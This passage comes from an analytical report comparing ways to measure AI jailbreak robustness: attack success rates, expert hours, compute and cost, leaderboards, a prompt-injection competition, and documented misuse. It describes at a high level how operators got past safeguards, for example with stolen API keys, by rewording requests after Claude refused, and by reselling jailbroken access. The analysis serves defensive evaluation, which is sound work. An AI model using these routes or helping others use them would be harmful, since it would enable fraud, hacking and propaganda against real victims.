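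But partial protection is worth more when the harm is greater. In the same example, safeguards that stopped 90% of attacks would prevent 9,000 expected deaths a year. A rule that treated this system as unprotected would give developers no reason to make improvements that fell short of perfect protection.

Both arguments are correct, but the reply's baseline is an unprotected system, while the critics' baseline is not releasing the system. Safeguards that prevent 9,000 deaths still leave 1,000 that would not happen if the developer kept the system private. Whether to release it then depends on its benefits and on what other systems attackers could use, neither of which can be determined by measuring robustness.

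Delay reduces harm only if someone uses the extra time. A provider might detect the attacker, a software company might fix its product, or a health authority might stockpile a treatment. Clymer and colleagues model such preparation as a lower chance that an attack succeeds or less harm when it does. But some harms might happen too fast for any response. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the extreme example that no amount of surveillance would stop someone who could destroy the universe by snapping their fingers.

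The strict rule makes the most sense for open-weight models with catastrophic abilities. According to the same discussion, a developer loses many ways to control a model once it releases the weights. It can't patch the copies people have already downloaded, so one published method of removing the safeguards would keep working on them. A provider that hosts its own model can still respond after a break, so the difficulty of finding the next jailbreak matters more for hosted systems.

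## Which measures agree with each other and with observed misuse

In test theory, a robustness score has convergent validity if other ways of attacking the same systems rank them in the same order. It has predictive validity if systems with better scores are misused less. A score can have the first without the second, just as two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree and both be wrong. Researchers have some evidence that measures of robustness agree with each other, but almost none that any of them predicts misuse.

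### Random and expert searches

FAR.AI's leaderboard used two searches, one that combined attack techniques at random and one in which an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations. Timm and colleagues compared the searches' average success rates in each of the five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two systems that broke. The ten pairs of system and domain fell in nearly the same order under both searches, with a rank correlation of 0.93 and a linear correlation of 0.95.

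With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the rank correlation would run from about 0.7 to 0.98 even if the pairs were independent, and they are not, because they come from only two systems. In the two biology pairs, neither search found a universal jailbreak, and a couple of very low values can raise a correlation considerably.

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and found no new ones. But the two searches used the same techniques, requests and judge, so they had little chance of finding different weak points. Their agreement is good evidence that the result is repeatable, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

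The searches also differ in the size of the gap they found. Random search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok as on Gemini, while the expert found 1.7 times as many, so the order of the two systems is more reliable than any ratio between them.

UK AISI's expert hours provide a more independent check because the institute used its own people and methods. Like FAR.AI, Davies found biology much better defended than other areas. The two organisations' results for GPT-5.5 differ, but OpenAI changed the safeguards between the tests.

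### Cheap tests that predict expensive ones

Running a full set of attacks takes a lot of computing, so a quick test that predicted the results would be valuable. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) looked for one using 33 small open-weight models. The full set consisted of six automated attacks on 300 harmful requests, which produced 727 prompts per request and more than 7 million attempts across the models. A request counted as broken if any of its prompts worked. The paper tried to predict these results from three quick tests: two fast attacks that need special access to the model, and the plain request with no attack.

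The abstract of the workshop paper by Beyer and colleagues reports that individual tests reached a linear correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.97 with the full set of attacks. The longer version reports 0.87 and 0.94. The linear and rank figures come from different tests. One of the fast attacks best predicted how high the attack success rate would be for each model, while the plain requests best predicted how the models would rank.

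Ranking models by how often they answered plain harmful requests put roughly nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as the full set of attacks. This is surprising because most models answered fewer than 5% of the plain requests. The plain requests took about a second per request on a fast graphics processor, compared with 29 minutes for the full set. A plausible explanation for the agreement is that a model that sometimes answers plain harmful requests has a generally weak tendency to refuse, which any attack can exploit.

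The plain test needs enough requests to catch rare failures. If a model answers 0.5% of plain requests, a test with 50 requests has a 78% chance of recording no answers, and a test with 300 has a 22% chance. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models best once the test included 50 or more, and they expect the number needed to rise as models improve.

FAR.AI's plain requests allow a rough check on leading systems. Grok 4.5 answered far more of them than the other three systems did, which correctly marks it as the weakest. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, so a plain-request test would have tied them, although only Gemini had universal jailbreaks.

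The correlations may also be less general than they look. Many of the 33 models that Beyer and colleagues tested were variants of Llama 3 8B, so the study covers fewer than 33 independent designs. The researchers describe the full set of attacks as a stand-in for real red-teaming, but it was entirely automated. Tests that need little compute look useful for sorting weak models and for checking a model during training, but they are unproven for comparing strong systems.

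### Live attacks and replayed attacks

Public competitions let researchers compare live attacks with later replays of the same attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attackers had to use prompt injection to make an AI agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

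Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in both tests, with attack success rates of 0.5% in the live competition and 2.5% in the replay. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust in the live competition, at 8.5%, but not in the replay, where its rate of 45% was lower than Nova 1 Premier's 51% and Qwen3 VL's 53%.

The replay also suggests that these models differ along roughly a single scale of robustness. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would be no more likely than others to work elsewhere.

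Individual successes were less repeatable than the ranking. Some attacks failed when the researchers retried them on the same model, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

### Judges and leaderboards

Different judges can rank attacks in almost opposite orders. Nguyen and colleagues found that a translation attack ranked first under keyword matching and last under a stricter judge. The judges seem to agree more on which models are more robust. The table shows success rates averaged over all eight attacks.

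| Model | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

All three judges rank the three models in the same order, although their rates differ greatly. If the second and third judges had ranked the models at random, the chance of both matching the first would have been 1 in 36. But all three judged the same attacks, and three old, small models are a very limited test. Averaging over several attacks probably helped the rankings agree, because it reduces the effect of a judge's errors on any one kind of response.

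Commercial leaderboards are harder to interpret. In July 2026, the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, which sells security products, put the best Claude models above 93 points and GPT-5.5 at 78. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at about the same time and found no universal jailbreak for either. F5's score for GPT-5.5 had risen by 13 points since the previous edition, and an outsider can't tell how much of the rise came from better safeguards and how much from changes to the test.

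MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, has tried to remove this ambiguity. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), choices other than the attacks could still affect the results of earlier versions. The new version specifies the whole procedure so that testers can compare later results with a fixed reference.

### General ability

A measure of robustness should also be distinct from measures of other properties. If it only tracked a model's general ability, testers could use a capability benchmark instead.

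*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan and UK AISI held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios. They succeeded with every model on every target behaviour, so all 22 would fail a pass-or-fail test, but the share of attempts that succeeded differed between models.

UK AISI found a weak link between ability and robustness in this competition's attacks (R² = 0.097). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between robustness and scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. Dziemian and colleagues found a link of almost the same strength in their newer competition, with a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success.

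With only 13 models, the 95% interval for that second correlation runs from about −0.73 to 0.29, which is compatible with either no link or a fairly strong one. Individual comparisons are more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. When Gray Swan and UK AISI replayed attacks from the earlier competition, o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in robustness despite having similar abilities.

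Within one developer's model family, more capable models may also be more robust. The attack success rate was 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Greater capability isn't necessarily the cause, because companies also decide which of their systems get the most advanced safeguards.

### Safeguards in documented misuse

The main public evidence about misuse comes from AI developers' own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse". The table below lists six of them, and its last column is a judgement based on the published details. Some of the operators used stolen API keys, which let their programs use somebody else's paid account.

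| Operation | How the operators dealt with safeguards | Reported effort | Likely effect of a tougher system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies targeting Ukraine and European governments | Anthropic describes no bypass | Not stated | Slower work, since they used Claude to rebuild malware whenever security software detected it |
| Chinese-speaking group researching software flaws | Anthropic describes no bypass | Not stated | Partial, since defenders do similar research |
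| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Used a victim's stolen API key | One key worked for about three weeks | Refusals might have slowed them, but account bans would have hit the key's owner |
| French-speaking hacktivist attacking political parties | Switched between stolen API keys | Built a scanner to find exposed keys, then ran for a month on them | Much the same |
| Russian-aligned propaganda on a Central African radio station | Reworded requests after Claude objected | Apparently very little | Small, since Claude had already refused the most dangerous request |
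| French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | Asked for rewritten news articles | Apparently very little | Small, since each request looked fairly ordinary |

Anthropic may have left out jailbreaks that the operators used, since a company has good reason not to publish one that works. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how often attackers need jailbreaks, but they show other ways around a provider's defences.

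Stolen keys are the most important of these. They give an attacker free computing power and make the activity look like the legitimate customer's. They also make account bans much less effective, because an attacker with a supply of keys loses almost nothing when one stops working. Robustness tests that focus on refusals and filters do not detect this weakness.

The radio operation is the clearest case of a refusal making a difference. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In another exchange, Claude objected to a system that scored journalists on their political loyalty. The operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. A single attempt or a few retries would model this attacker better than hours of expert red-teaming,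 which neither workaround resembles.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its best-protected models. The only misuse it found was one case of distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This result is encouraging and consistent with strong safeguards deterring attackers, but it could also reflect the models having fewer users for less time. Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period, and Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. Some misuse from those weeks may also not have come to light by the end of August, because investigations take time.

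OpenAI's investigations show why making one system harder to jailbreak might only move misuse elsewhere. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Most of the case studies listed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concern scams and covert influence operations, which can use text that is harmless by itself.

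Some attackers evidently work hard to get access to a more capable system instead of choosing the weakest one. A Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Kriminal.ai, by contrast, resold jailbroken access to Grok, the cheapest system to break on FAR.AI's leaderboard. That fits the leaderboard's ranking, but it is only one case, and Kriminal.ai's operators may have had other reasons for choosing Grok.

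Timm and colleagues found jailbreak techniques on social media, forums and chat servers as well as in research papers. This shows that jailbreaks are available. But a post's popularity doesn't show how many people used the jailbreak for harm, since many who tried it may only have wanted to see whether it worked.

Evidence about the gravest harms is thinner still. Timm and colleagues cite reports that individuals used AI to plan shootings and bombings and that a terrorist group used it in its operations, but they do not say whether any of these users had to defeat a safeguard. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic's report also covers biological misuse, including a request for help making a virus more harmful. Cases like these matter because the harm could be severe, but there are too few to calculate a rate.

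### The missing link between scores and misuse

No published study appears to correlate a robustness score with rates of real misuse. Dziemian and colleagues write that their success rates should not be used to measure security in real use, partly because their attackers could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on the quality of harmful answers does not establish that an automated score measures actual harm.

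Such a study would first need to count misuse, and providers can only count what somebody notices. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. It discovered the radio operation only after a tip from outside investigators. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, but it included only accounts with enough detail to study. Quick or unsuccessful attempts probably leave less detail, so the sample may overrepresent long operations.

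Better detection can make a provider look worse. Suppose two providers each face 1,000 attempts at misuse. The first stops 90% of them and later detects half of the 100 that succeed, so it reports 50 cases. The second stops 40% and detects only 5% of the 600 that succeed, so it reports 30. The second provider has six times as much misuse but reports fewer cases. This scenario is realistic because a company that invests in safeguards is likely to invest in detection as well.

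Each provider also decides what to publish. One may describe a few unusual operations in depth, while another counts every banned account. A fair comparison would require every company to use the same definition of misuse and the same detection methods. It would also require the number of attempts, including failures, because a service with 100 times as many users could have more cases even if it were much better defended.

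Attackers can also switch systems. In the same example, suppose that half of the first provider's attackers move to the second. Successful misuse falls from 100 cases to 50 at the first provider and rises from 600 to 900 at the second. The link between robustness and misuse now looks stronger, but total misuse has risen from 700 cases to 950. Even a strong correlation between providers would therefore not show that tougher safeguards reduce harm overall.

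There are also too few leading systems for a convincing comparison. If a study ranked four systems by robustness and by misuse, the two rankings would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly by luck, and an imperfect match would be weaker evidence.

A provider could learn more by studying its own system before and after it strengthens a safeguard, or by giving the new safeguard to a random half of its users first. The same investigators could apply the same detection methods to both periods or both groups, which would avoid most differences in reporting and user numbers. Attackers might still open a second account or move to another company.

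Undetected cases would remain, but epidemiologists have a way to estimate them. If two independent methods find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear on both lists, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m.

If a provider's own tools found 80 operations, outsiders found 20, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 160, including 70 that neither had found. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous operations, which seems likely here.

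### The five measures compared

The table collects the evidence on each measure. The last column refers to the misuse cases above, and none of its entries is a test of whether the measure predicts misuse.

| Measure | Does it separate today's strongest systems? | How repeatable is it? | Which attacker does it represent? | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, one attempt | Barely on fixed tests, where rates are close to zero | High with the same attacks and judge, low if either changes | Someone who tries once | Weak: the radio operator dropped a request after one refusal |
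| Success over k attempts | Yes, if testers choose k well | Good for a fixed attack, but the order of systems can change with k | A persistent attacker whom nobody bans | Weak: operators reworded requests, and stolen keys let some keep going |
| Expert hours | Probably, but published times use different stopping rules | Low, since most figures come from one trial by one team | A specialist, often with special access | None: no case describes a long search for a jailbreak |
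| Computing power | Unknown, since most tests use small open-weight models | High if testers count operations in the same way | A program attacking a model that the attacker runs | None: no case describes an automated search for a jailbreak |
| Money | Not yet, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both cost "over $14,200" | Good for the order of systems, poor for the prices | Someone with FAR.AI's toolkit and free replacement accounts | Indirect: criminals trade in stolen keys and jailbroken access |

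Money is the measure closest to what criminals in these cases bought and sold, but they mostly traded access. The price of a stolen key shows how cheaply an attacker can replace a banned account, a cost that FAR.AI's figures leave out. Testers could record how many accounts an attack would lose to bans and multiply by that price. This could substantially change the total cost of attacking a system that bans attackers quickly, and the result would depend partly on how well the provider's customers protect their keys.
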